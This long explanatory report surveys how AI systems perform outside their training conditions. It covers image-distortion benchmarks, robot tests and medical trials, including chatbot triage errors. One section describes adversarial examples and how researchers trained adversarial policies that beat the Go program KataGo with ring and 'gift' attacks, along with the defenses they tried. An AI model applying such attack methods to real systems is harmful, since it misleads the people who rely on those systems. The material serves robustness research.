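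To find the cues the network used, the researchers mapped which pixels most influenced its output, and trained a second program to alter an X-ray until the network classified it as belonging to the other group. Both methods pointed partly to the lungs, but also to the lettering at the edge of the image and the position of the patient's shoulders. Pasting the lettering from an infected patient's X-ray onto an uninfected patient's raised the network's estimate that the second patient had COVID-19. This is much stronger evidence of a shortcut than a drop in the score, because the researchers changed the lettering without changing the lungs. It doesn't show that shortcuts caused the whole drop, though. Some people with COVID-19 have clear lungs, and a collection with more of their X-rays would be harder for both people and networks to classify.

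### Eye screening, then and now

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes, and screening programs photograph patients' eyes to find it early. In *Multicenter, Head-to-Head, Real-World Validation Study of Seven Automated Artificial Intelligence Diabetic Retinopathy Screening Systems* (2021), Aaron Lee and colleagues tested seven commercial algorithms from five companies on 311,604 photographs of 23,724 veterans, which hospitals in Seattle and Atlanta had taken during routine screening.

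The algorithms' performance varied widely. The most sensitive one flagged 86% of the patients whom the hospitals' human graders had marked for referral, and the least sensitive flagged 51%. Specificity, the share of healthy patients whom an algorithm correctly passes, ranged from 60% to 84%. For a subset of patients, experts independently determined the right answer, and most of the algorithms did no better than the hospitals' graders. One was significantly worse than the graders at detecting the most advanced stage of the disease. Lee and colleagues did not reveal which company made which algorithm, so hospitals can't use the results to choose among them, and readers can't compare each result with the accuracy its maker advertised.

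A larger study, published in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025, found better results. Alicja Rudnicka and colleagues ran eight commercial systems on about 1.2 million photographs from more than 200,000 visits to a screening program in north-east London. The systems flagged between about 84% and 99% of the cases that might need treatment or closer monitoring, and at least 96% of the moderate to severe ones. Their accuracy was also similar across ethnic groups, despite a common worry that networks trained mostly on one population would be less accurate for others.

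The least sensitive system in London did about as well as the most sensitive one in the American study. The products have probably improved, but other differences could also explain the result. Eight of the 25 invited companies took part, and a company that doubts its product has good reason to decline. The cameras, patients and grading rules also differed between the studies.

A different mix of patients can change the overall result even if a network performs as well as before on each kind of case. A network that catches 98% of severe cases and 80% of mild ones will catch 89% overall if half the cases are severe, but only 82% if one in ten is severe. To distinguish this effect from a real loss of skill, researchers need to record severity, camera type and image quality for each patient and compare results on similar cases, but many published validations report only the overall figure.

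Researchers also learn little about harm from external validation. Both eye studies used photographs that human graders had already assessed, and the algorithms did not influence anyone's treatment, so the missed cases injured no one. In a working clinic, the next yearly photograph might catch a missed mild case in time, but a patient with advanced disease could lose their sight before then. False alarms can also cause harm if they fill specialists' appointments. How often these harms occur depends on what patients and clinics do with the results, and researchers can measure that only by following patients after a system is in use.

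## Laboratory tests with distorted images, hostile opponents and real machines

A re-test in a new hospital or forest covers only the conditions found there, but in a laboratory researchers can create conditions that would seldom occur in use. They have distorted photographs until people could hardly recognize them, trained opponents to look for a Go program's mistakes, and moved controllers from simulators to robot arms. The best image networks did at least as well as people on the distorted photographs. The Go program was stronger than any human player, but it lost almost every game to an opponent that amateurs can beat.

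### Distorted photographs

In 2019 Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich released ImageNet-C, a set of artificially damaged copies of ImageNet's validation images. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) counts 75 corruptions, which imitate noise, blur, bad weather and digital faults. Many networks that did well on the clean photographs did badly on the damaged ones. In experiments from about the same time, people coped with distortion far better than networks did.

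Scores on ImageNet-C have since risen, partly because the training data changed. The networks of 2019 were trained mostly on ImageNet's clean photographs. Newer ones are trained on hundreds of millions of pictures from the web, many of them already blurred, noisy or heavily compressed. A high score may therefore only mean that the training data included similar damage.

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) designed six distortions that rarely occur on the web. They applied each one at five strengths to 273 photographs from each of 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair, which produced more than 130,000 images. They then tested 58 vision networks and 19 university students. Each student sat in a dark cabin and saw 600 images, for 11,400 trials in all. Each image stayed on the screen for 2.5 seconds, and the student then had two seconds to click on one of 16 icons, so guessing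 would be right about 6% of the time.

| Distortion | Average person | Best person | EVA-G (best network overall) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic: other pictures of similar color replace each tile | 50.8% | 58.0% | 48.8% |
| Vertical lines: short bent strokes replace the picture | 43.6% | 55.3% | 53.6% |
| Glitch: strips and colors shift sideways | 71.0% | 78.7% | 70.8% |
| Checkerboard: squares are alternately too bright and too dark | 53.1% | 63.4% | 97.2% |
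| Shapes: circles, stars and squares cover the picture | 34.3% | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers: scraps of other photographs cover the picture | 29.1% | 35.7% | 53.4% |
| Average | 47.0% | 55.2% | 67.5% |

EVA-G's lead comes entirely from the last three distortions. On the first three, it scored about as well as the average person or better, but always below the best person. Other networks did slightly better than EVA-G on those three. Older networks were far behind. A ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet, for example, averaged 19.9%. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from 2024, averaged 54.1%, almost level with the best people.

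The "best person" is a modest standard here. Each student saw only two of the six distortions, so the best person on each distortion was the best of about six. These students had 2.5 seconds per image and no practice on that distortion. But the networks had no practice on it either, and networks from a few years earlier would have done much worse than the best person, so Li and colleagues are right to call this a real change.

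At full strength, the stickers cover about 92% of the object and leave hardly anything recognizable. Li and colleagues think some networks still identify the object from the bits of background visible between the stickers. This shortcut works for boats because they are usually on water in photographs, but a network that relies on it could miss a boat on a trailer.

Li and colleagues also retrained one network on 336,000 images with the six distortions, to show that such images still contain enough information to classify them. The network's accuracy rose from 51% to 94% on vertical lines and from 25% to 67% on stickers. The result also supports the suspicion about ImageNet-C, because it shows how much a network gains from training on a particular kind of damage.

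### Different mistakes with the same score

Two observers can have the same accuracy and fail on different images. Error consistency measures how far their mistakes coincide:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share expected by chance, given their accuracies. κ is 1 if they fail on exactly the same images and 0 if their mistakes coincide no more often than they would by chance.

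Suppose a person and a network each get 80 of 100 images right. By chance they would agree on 68 (both right on 64 and both wrong on 4). This is a κ of 0, and the person correctly labels 16 of the 20 images the network gets wrong. If κ is 0.4, the person correctly labels about 10 of them.

Li and colleagues found values between 0 and 0.4 for their networks and the students, about the same range as in earlier work on older networks. (One of their captions gives 0.15 to 0.45.) Networks had become much more accurate, but their mistakes had not become more like people's. The experiment can't be used to judge how unusual this is, because two people also make different mistakes, and with only one student seeing each image, nobody measured by how much.

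For safety, a low κ can help or hurt. Suppose a person and a network each fail on 20 images in 100. If the person checks the network's answers and judges each image independently, both fail on only 4. If the network replaces the person, it still fails on 20, but the person would have got 16 of those right. Many protections against accidents assume human weaknesses. Rumble strips wake sleepy drivers, and road workers wear bright jackets because people notice them. Neither helps if a network mislabels a worker in a bright jacket. Other people on the road can't easily predict such a mistake, because they would have seen the worker themselves.

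### Ordinary edits

Much milder changes also cause errors. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied six networks from two widely used families, OpenAI's CLIP and Meta's DINOv2. These networks turn a picture into an embedding, a long list of numbers that other programs use to label the picture or estimate distances in it. A photograph and a compressed copy of it should get nearly the same embedding.

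The researchers made several copies of each photograph with different strengths of the same edit, and calculated the radius of the smallest ball that contains all the copies' embeddings. The radius is 0 if the edit doesn't change the embeddings and 1 if they scatter evenly in every direction. For JPEG compression, which nearly every picture on the web has gone through, the average radius was 0.038 for one DINOv2 network and 0.084 for a CLIP network of the same size. Programs that used the embeddings were less accurate when the radius was larger.

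| Average accuracy on ImageNet | Classifier using CLIP | Classifier using DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 68.4% | 86.6% |
| JPEG compression | 65.1% | 84.6% |
| Frost | 61.4% | 83.6% |
| Glass blur | 59.0% | 82.9% |

Liu and colleagues call the networks generally non-robust. That seems harsh for a loss of two points, though compression alone caused the better classifier to make about 15% more errors. Both families are several years old. The results are compatible with those of Li and colleagues, who compared networks with people. Liu and colleagues did not test any people, and a network can beat people on badly damaged pictures and still make extra mistakes on slightly damaged ones.

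Larger networks were not reliably more stable. The larger DINOv2 network had the smaller radius, but the larger CLIP networks mostly had a bigger one. Brief extra training on 20,000 photographs and their compressed copies brought the embeddings closer together and barely changed accuracy on the originals. Developers can therefore fix a problem like this with fairly little extra training once they know which edit to train for.

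### Opponents that search for mistakes

An attacker who looks for the change that makes a particular network fail can do more damage than blur or compression, which are the same for every network. An adversarial example is an input altered for this purpose. If the attacker has the network's weights, the method resembles training in reverse. A program keeps the weights fixed, calculates how each pixel affects the loss, and shifts the pixels slightly to increase it. The altered picture may look the same to a person. Attackers without the weights can try many inputs and watch the outputs, or build the example on a similar network and hope it also works on the target. Gupta and Passerone note that printed patches and stickers on real objects are among the most common physical attacks.

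An adversarial policy applies the same idea to behavior. The attacker only acts in the same environment as the other system, as any opponent or passer-by could, and doesn't directly alter that system's inputs. The best-known case is from the board game Go, in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by filling every empty point next to it, and wins by controlling more of the board.

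KataGo is the strongest Go program that anyone can download. Its network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program explores possible continuations before it moves. Each step of this exploration is a "visit", and more visits make the program stronger. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) estimates that at 4,096 visits per move KataGo was already much stronger than the best human players.

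KataGo had learned by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues trained a new network, starting from random weights, in games against a fixed copy of KataGo. They used only the attacker's own moves as training data, so that it would learn to beat KataGo rather than imitate it. When the attacker looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's moves, which did not require access to the weights. An untrained attacker would have lost every game to the full program and learned little, so the researchers started it against early, weak versions and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

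The first attacker got KataGo to pass when the official computer scoring put the attacker ahead, then passed too, which ended the game. This trick won 99.9% of games against KataGo without look-ahead. The researchers then forbade KataGo to pass too early and trained a second attacker. It won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the original KataGo at 4,096 visits, and 95.7% against the version that could not pass too early. Against KataGo at 10 million visits, where a single move takes over an hour on a good home computer, the second attacker still won 72% of 50 games. Training it took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

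The second attacker wins by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a smaller group, then capturing the ring. KataGo overestimates how safe the ring is. For most of the game, its network estimates its chance of winning at above 99%, and the estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture, too late to prevent it. Beginners can learn to see the danger, and the attacker loses to human amateurs because it otherwise plays badly.

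KataGo's developer, David Wu, has suggested that networks of this kind seem to judge whether a group is safe by passing information from each stone to its neighbors, and that this procedure fails when the group forms a ring. Rings are rare when strong programs play each other, so self-play supplied few examples from which to correct the mistake.

People could copy the attack because it is a plan rather than a particular sequence of moves. One of the researchers, an expert player, studied the attacker's games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server in more than 90% of games, without help from a computer. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage that would let a human professional beat practically anyone. Other players have used the method against several other strong Go programs.

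For comparison, Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, played an official match against KataGo in 2026. According to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026), he received two extra stones and more time because people can no longer match the best programs on even terms. He won two of the three games, apparently by ordinary good play. By that measure, KataGo is about two stones stronger than the best human, yet it can be more than nine stones weaker than a player who knows about the rings.

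### Three attempts at a defense

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three ways of removing the weakness. Wu had begun the first in December 2022 by starting a small share of KataGo's practice games from ring positions, and the original attacker soon stopped winning. For the second, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest attacker and then the attacker against the improved KataGo, over nine rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, in which each layer combines information from neighboring points, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained the new Go program until it played at about the level of the best humans.

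They then trained new attackers against each defended program. The second row of the table comes from their project website, *Adversarial policies in Go*.

| Defense | New attack | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions (December 2023 network) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same network | Same attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| Same network | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
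| Practice on ring positions (May 2024 network) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same network | Ring, newly trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Same network | Same attack | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't capture one in return, because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position. That rule rarely matters in ordinary games, so the network had probably not learned when it does.

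The two defenses that used known attacks in training stopped or nearly stopped those attacks, and new attacks took more computing power and often won less. After the nine rounds, the newly trained attacker rarely won once KataGo used 4,096 visits. But new attackers kept succeeding with slightly different forms of the ring attack. A person would see little difference between these forms and find the right answer to each about equally easily. The networks did not apply what they had learned from one form to the next, and the new attackers often needed only a small fraction of the computing power used to train the program they beat.

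The transformer result is also evidence against the idea that convolution alone causes the weakness. Self-play is now a more likely cause, since a program that only plays itself may never explore certain positions. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Tseng and colleagues report that a network combining convolution with a transformer handles ring positions better than a purely convolutional network but still gets some of them wrong.

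In August 2026 KataGo's main training run switched to transformers, which its developers call stronger and more efficient than all earlier models. Their announcements include no results against ring attacks. Tseng's transformer lost 78% of its games against one such attack, so the new design alone is unlikely to have solved the problem.

### What a deliberate attack implies about accidents

A pedestrian doesn't practice a million times against a copy of a car's software to find out how to be run over. It is therefore fair to ask whether attacks like these say anything about systems that nobody is trying to defeat. One way to approach this is to split the failure rate into two parts:

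failure rate = chance of meeting the dangerous situation × chance of failing in it

An attacker makes it almost certain that KataGo will face the ring positions it handles badly, so a win rate of 97% estimates only how often KataGo loses once it faces them. Without an attacker, the chance of facing them was tiny. Amateurs and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had ever exploited the ring weakness. If all its opponents had kept playing ordinary Go, it would have kept winning.

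Still, the attack is relevant to accidents. The weakness covers a whole family of positions, so one could come up by chance, which is much less likely for a weakness that depends on the exact value of every pixel. Wu had noticed before the attack that programs of this type misjudge rings. KataGo's estimate of its chances gave no warning, so a safety mechanism that takes over when the network is unsure would not have acted in time. Several independently built programs had the same weakness, so a second network run alongside the first may not catch its mistakes.

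How often a situation comes up also depends on how widely people use the system. Something that happens once in 10 million miles will probably never happen to a given driver, but a fleet that covers 5 million miles a week will encounter it about every two weeks. If the network nearly always fails in that situation, the company has a serious problem that the network's average score would not have shown.

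Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should have been one of the easiest places to make a network robust. The program plays far better than people, its opponent can only place a stone or pass, and it already trains by playing contests. If defenses fail in Go, the researchers expect more trouble in open-ended uses. This is reasonable as a warning but weak as a prediction, because Go programs may be unusually vulnerable, as Wang and colleagues accept. If self-play is the cause, a network that learned from recordings of real traffic might not share the weakness. It may have other weaknesses, and a search is a good way to find them.

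For uses with real opponents, such as fraud detection or computer security, the first part of the formula is no longer small, because people will look for the dangerous situation and tell each other about it. The Go results apply almost directly to these uses. However, developers can watch for new attacks and update the system while the attacks are going on, an advantage KataGo lacked in the experiments.

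### From the simulator to the robot

Robots also let researchers test a network outside its training conditions. Learning by trial and error can take millions of attempts, which would wear out a real robot arm, so developers often train the controller in a simulator. The simulator-to-hardware gap is the performance the controller loses when it runs on a real machine. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) surveys the gap's sources and remedies.

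Friction is one source of differences between simulation and reality. Simulators calculate contact between objects with simplified formulas, while a real finger's grip on a mug depends on dust, moisture and wear. A push that slides a mug across a simulated table may tip it over on a sticky real one.

Real machines also respond with a delay, because the camera, computer and motor each take time. If 50 milliseconds pass between an image and the resulting movement, an arm moving at half a meter per second has traveled 2.5 centimeters, enough to miss a handle. Sensors add noise too, and a depth camera may give wrong distances for glass or shiny metal. Training can make these problems worse, because a controller that earns more reward by exploiting an error in the simulator will learn to depend on it.

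Randomized training reduces the gap between simulation and the real machine. Before each simulated attempt, the training program picks new values for friction, weight, delay, lighting and sensor noise from a range the developers have chosen. A controller that relies on one exact value fails in most attempts, so training favors one that works across the whole range. If the controller keeps a record of the last few seconds, it can also learn to adjust, for example by gripping harder when an object starts to slip. The real robot's conditions should then fall within the range covered in training. In 2018 OpenAI trained a robot hand this way to turn a block with its fingers, and controllers trained without the variation did far worse on the real hand.

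The method covers only the conditions the developers thought to vary. If a cable pulls on the real arm and the simulator has no cable, no range of friction values will make up for the omission. A very wide range can also produce a slow, cautious controller, because the controller has to work on ice as well as on rubber. Developers can narrow the range by measuring the real machine, as the builders of the racing drone Swift did when they refined its training with data from real flights.

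The gap between simulation and reality affects tests as well as training. *X2Real* (2026) points out that somebody often has to set up the scene, watch for danger and judge the result for each trial on a real robot. Developers comparing many versions of a controller therefore run most of the comparisons in simulators. A simulated success rate is useful for choosing between versions, but it can be too high if the simulator leaves out whatever makes the real task hard.

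### Success rates of recent robots

Many robots now run on generalist policies, single networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements for many different tasks. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) compared three systems on a real robot, with five attempts at each task and four tasks of each kind.

| Kind of instruction | π0.5 | TiPToP | Pigey |
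|---|---|---|---|
| Put a named object in a place | 95% | 80% | 100% |
| Work out the object from general knowledge | 0% | 90% | 100% |
| Work out the object from a condition, such as "smallest" | 0% | 95% | 100% |

π0.5 could put a doll in a basket every time when the instruction named the doll. When the instruction asked for the thing a child sleeps with, it failed every time. The objects were largely the same, so the wording alone probably took it from near-perfect to useless. The other two systems handled both kinds of instruction well, so the problem is solvable. Pigey is the researchers' own system, though, and its perfect score covers 60 attempts. By the rule of three, its failure rate on such tasks could still be as high as 5%, or five failures a day for a household robot that does a hundred tasks.

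Results vary much more when the tasks need precise movements. *PyRUA-REAL* (2026) tested robot-control programs on arrangements of objects that the developers had kept hidden from them, before and after a round of improvement:

| Task | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pour liquid into a cup | 59% | 100% |
| Stack bowls | 0% | 86% |
| Fasten screws | 9% | 82% |
| Fold clothes | 41% | 59% |
| Make toast | 29% | 29% |
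| Plug in a charger | 11% | 23% |
| Insert a key | 0% | 18% |
| Store a laptop and headphones | 0% | 0% |

Some of these gains are very large for one round. But the programs relied partly on depth readings from a simulator, so scores might be lower with a real camera. The percentages for pouring are consistent with 44 attempts, which would leave room for a true failure rate of up to about 7%. For now, a buyer could let the robot pour drinks but should not let it use the toaster.

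Homes and workplaces vary in more ways than a list of tasks can capture. Physical Intelligence, the company that built π0.5, tested it in 2025 in only a few homes, none of which were in its training data. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) reports that generalist policies still struggle in ordinary environments and can fail when the camera's position, the height of the table or the phrasing of the request changes. Four such factors with ten possible values each give 10,000 combinations. The study ran more than 700 real trials per task, but even that many would cover only about 7% of the combinations.

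They therefore had a program choose each new trial. After every attempt, the program updated a statistical model of where the robot succeeds and fails, then picked the combination that would add the most information. Like the attackers in Go, this method can find weak spots much faster than random testing. But because the trials are not a random sample of household conditions, the share that fail is not an estimate of how often the robot would fail in a home. To estimate that, researchers must first measure how common each combination is in real homes and then weight the model's predictions accordingly.

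## Clinical trials and field studies in medicine

A network can read scans well and still leave patients no better off, because they also need someone to take a usable image, a doctor to act on the result, and a way to come back for treatment. Clinical trials and field studies include these steps, which laboratory tests leave out. Their results range from a large rise in the number of cancers found to no clear benefit.

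In a randomized trial, researchers decide by chance who gets care with the system and who gets ordinary care. If the groups are large, they will be similar in age, illness and nearly everything else, so a difference in how they fare is probably due to the system. The trial estimates

effect = average outcome with the system available − average outcome without it

Researchers normally analyze patients in the group they were randomly assigned to, even if the doctor ignored the system. The measured effect therefore reflects ignored warnings, slow software and time lost to false alarms, and it can be zero even for a very accurate network.

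### Eye screening in Thailand

Google built a neural network to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020), Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed and interviewed nurses at eleven clinics in Thailand to see how the network worked in practice. Nurses had previously photographed patients' eyes and emailed the pictures to a specialist, often in batches covering several weeks, then typically waited another week or two for the answers. The network could give a result while the patient was still in the clinic.

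Google's screening system rejected more than a fifth of the images from clinics, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Google had trained the network on high-quality scans and set it to reject any image below a certain standard, but the nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light. Patients whose images were rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. The system also had to process each image over the internet, and several clinics had slow connections. One nurse said that her clinic had screened only ten patients in two hours.

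The network was accurate, and its weakness lay elsewhere. Between December 2018 and March 2020, the Thai national screening program used it on 7,651 patients, with specialists checking every image. The network detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the specialists, and both correctly cleared about 95% of the other patients.

Refusing a blurred picture is safer than guessing, but an accuracy figure doesn't count the patients who are refused and then never see a specialist. Suppose 1,000 patients have sight-threatening disease, the network rejects the pictures of 200, and half of those never get to the specialist. The program loses 100 patients this way, while the network misses 8.6% of the other 800, or about 69. In that case, better lighting or a free bus to the specialist could save more people's sight than a better network.

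Commercial systems now do well on pictures from established screening programs, as the London evaluation of eight products found. Google reports in *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* that its system has screened more than 200,000 patients worldwide. Results still depend on who takes the pictures. In an American study described in The Hospitalist, 42.5% of the photographs from primary care clinics were unusable, compared with 14.5% from specialist clinics. Some showed an eyelid or the curtains, although the camera operators had been trained. The follow-up rate was also lower in primary care, at 58% against 80% in specialist clinics.

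### Breast screening in Sweden

The strongest evidence that a network can improve care comes from MASAI, a randomized trial of about 106,000 women in Sweden's breast screening program. Two radiologists normally read each mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. In the AI group, a commercial program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, one radiologist read examinations scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10. The program also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

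The researchers first checked that the new procedure was safe. Among the first 80,033 women, it found 6.1 cancers per 1,000, compared with 5.1 for ordinary double reading, according to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*. That difference was just within the range chance could explain, but detection had clearly not dropped much. The false alarm rate was 1.5% in both groups.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, reports that over the whole trial, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other group, a difference of 29%. Radiologists' reading work fell by 44%. This reduction follows almost directly from the design. If every examination gets one reading and a fraction *d* gets a second, there are 1 + *d* readings per woman instead of 2, so a 44% cut means that about 12% of the examinations had two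 readers.

Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. A better measure is the number of interval cancers, which cause symptoms between a negative screening result and the next appointment. They make up around 30% of the cancers in screened women and tend to be aggressive, according to *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*. If the network helps radiologists find dangerous tumors early, interval cancers should become rarer.

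In the trial's final analysis, published in *The Lancet* in early 2026, the rate of interval cancers was 12% lower in the AI group, at 1.55 per 1,000 women (82 women) against 1.76 (93 women) in the control group. The true rate with AI could be anywhere from about a third lower to almost a fifth higher than without it. The researchers had designed the trial to show that the AI group did not do appreciably worse, and it succeeded, but it did not establish that AI reduced interval cancers.

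The trial's sensitivity figure looks more impressive. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found:

- With AI: 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%
- Without AI: 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76) = about 74%

But this calculation counts finding a harmless cancer as a success. Radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening in the AI group, but only 0.2 fewer appeared between screenings. Without AI, the other 1.2 might have turned up at a later screening, or never. The expert panel thinks most of the extra detections were worthwhile, because they were mainly small, invasive tumors that had not reached the lymph nodes. That is plausible, and the next rounds of screening could help to confirm it, because radiologists should find fewer cancers in the same women later if the network found them early.

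The trial also shows how much of a network's apparent potential can be lost in use. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* reports that the same version of Transpara, run on old mammograms from Norway, gave its highest score, 10, to 45% of the interval cancers. Acting on those scores might have prevented nearly half of them. In Sweden, though, a score of 10 only meant that a second radiologist read the mammogram, which would have happened anyway without the AI, and the radiologists still had to agree that the mark was worth following up.

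Even if the fall in interval cancers was due to chance, the program found at least as many cancers with little more than half the reading work, which is a substantial gain for a country short of radiologists.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

Language models now give medical advice directly to patients. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested whether this advice helps. They gave 1,298 UK adults written scenarios, such as a student getting a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema, and asked them to name the conditions they suspected and choose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. They randomly assigned participants to use either one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use, mostly a web search or their own knowledge. Doctors had set the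 correct answers beforehand.

When the researchers gave the models the full text of the scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right action 56.3% of the time. People who used the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing an action, and they were worse at naming conditions. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies that a little under half of that group named one.

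The models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because people left out information. Of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with a message that lacked important details. Small differences in wording also changed the advice. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

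Many participants who saw a relevant condition left it out of their answer. The models suggested 2.2 conditions per conversation on average, and about a third were right. Participants seem to have been poor at picking out the right ones, since only 39% of the conditions they listed were right. The scoring explains some of the loss, because an answer needed only one right condition and participants listed just 1.3 on average, which gave them fewer chances than the models had.

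Tests without human participants would not have predicted these results. In several scenarios, models scored above 80% on exam questions about the same conditions, while the people using them scored below 20%. The researchers also replaced the participants with a language model playing the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did poorly on different scenarios than real people did.

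The participants were not ill. A person in pain knows their own symptoms better than someone reading about them and has more reason to keep asking questions, though fear might make them worse at asking them. The experiment is good evidence that a model's score when tested alone overstates what its users will achieve, but weaker evidence of how large the gap is for real patients.

### ChatGPT Health and the figure of 52%

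OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, in January 2026. The next month, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that it had underestimated how urgently patients needed care in 52% of emergencies. Some news reports omitted that this figure covered only emergencies. For example, SAN's *AI outperforms doctors in diagnosis tests* stated that ChatGPT had underestimated how ill patients were in 52% of cases.

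The researchers tested ChatGPT Health on 60 cases they had written, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race and sex and whether a friend had played down the symptoms. Only four of the 60 cases were clear emergencies, accounting for 64 of the 960 responses. ChatGPT Health rated the urgency too low in 33 of those 64 (52%), each time advising the patient to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. SAN wrongly reported that ChatGPT Health had told such patients just to monitor themselves.

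The four cases covered only two conditions, each with and without test results. Severe asthma attacks accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, accounted for the other five. In a separate check on four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 responses. When patients had mild complaints and could have stayed at home, it sent 65% of them to a doctor.

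Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran the same cases on six general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They could not test ChatGPT Health itself, which was unavailable in Australia. The share of emergencies that the models rated too low depended heavily on the format:

| How the researchers asked | Emergencies rated too low |
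|---|---|
| Original wording, answer as a letter from A to D | 17% |
| Reworded as a patient might write it, answer as a letter | 21% |
| Reworded, answer in prose | 50% |

When the models answered in prose, they typically told the patient to seek care the same day and to go to the emergency department if, for example, a blood sugar reading was high. The scorers classed this advice as "within 24 to 48 hours" and therefore counted it as an error. When the models had to choose a lettered option in response to the same message, they usually chose the emergency department.

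The dispute is partly about medicine. The asthma patient had used an inhaler four times without relief but could still speak in full sentences. Ramaswamy and two other physicians classed this as an emergency based on published guidelines, but the clinician who checked answers for Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not think this was the only defensible view. If she is right, most of the 33 errors are debatable, but if the guidelines are right, ChatGPT Health would have left people who were struggling to breathe waiting a day or more. Either way, the 52% figure comes from two conditions in one format, so it can't be used to estimate how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies.

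The study's findings on suicide are harder to attribute to the format. ChatGPT Health is supposed to display a banner with a crisis line when a user is at risk. One case described a 27-year-old who had thought about taking pills. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only his symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when it also contained normal blood test results, which are irrelevant to the danger. Only four of the 14 cases of suicidal thoughts ever triggered the banner.

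Later tests on other cases found lower error rates. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 rated 4 of 50 high-risk breathing problems too low, and Grok 4.1 rated 11 too low. With so few cases, the true rate for ChatGPT-5.5 could be between about 2% and 19%. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) found 23 psychiatric emergencies that a chatbot had rated too low, all with high reported confidence, so a user could not have spotted the errors by looking for low confidence.

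### A second opinion in Kenya

Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma and often no senior colleague to ask, provide much of the primary care in Kenya. Penda Health, a private chain of clinics in and around Nairobi, added a tool called AI Consult to its medical records software. It uses GPT-4o to check the officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal with advice, which the officer can ignore.

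Korom and colleagues reported in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025) that clinical officers with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. OpenAI, which carried out the study with Penda, says it covered 39,849 visits.

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested whether fewer errors lead to fewer patients staying ill. In a trial at 16 Penda clinics, they randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without the tool, then phoned the patients 3 and 14 days later. They counted a treatment failure if a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned hospital care or suffered some other harm, such as a missed diagnosis.

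Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After the researchers adjusted for differences between officers and clinics, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the margin of error ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The raw and adjusted results differ in direction, possibly because the clinics' patients were split very unevenly between the two groups. One clinic had 1,088 patients with the tool and 401 without it, while another had 90 and 585.

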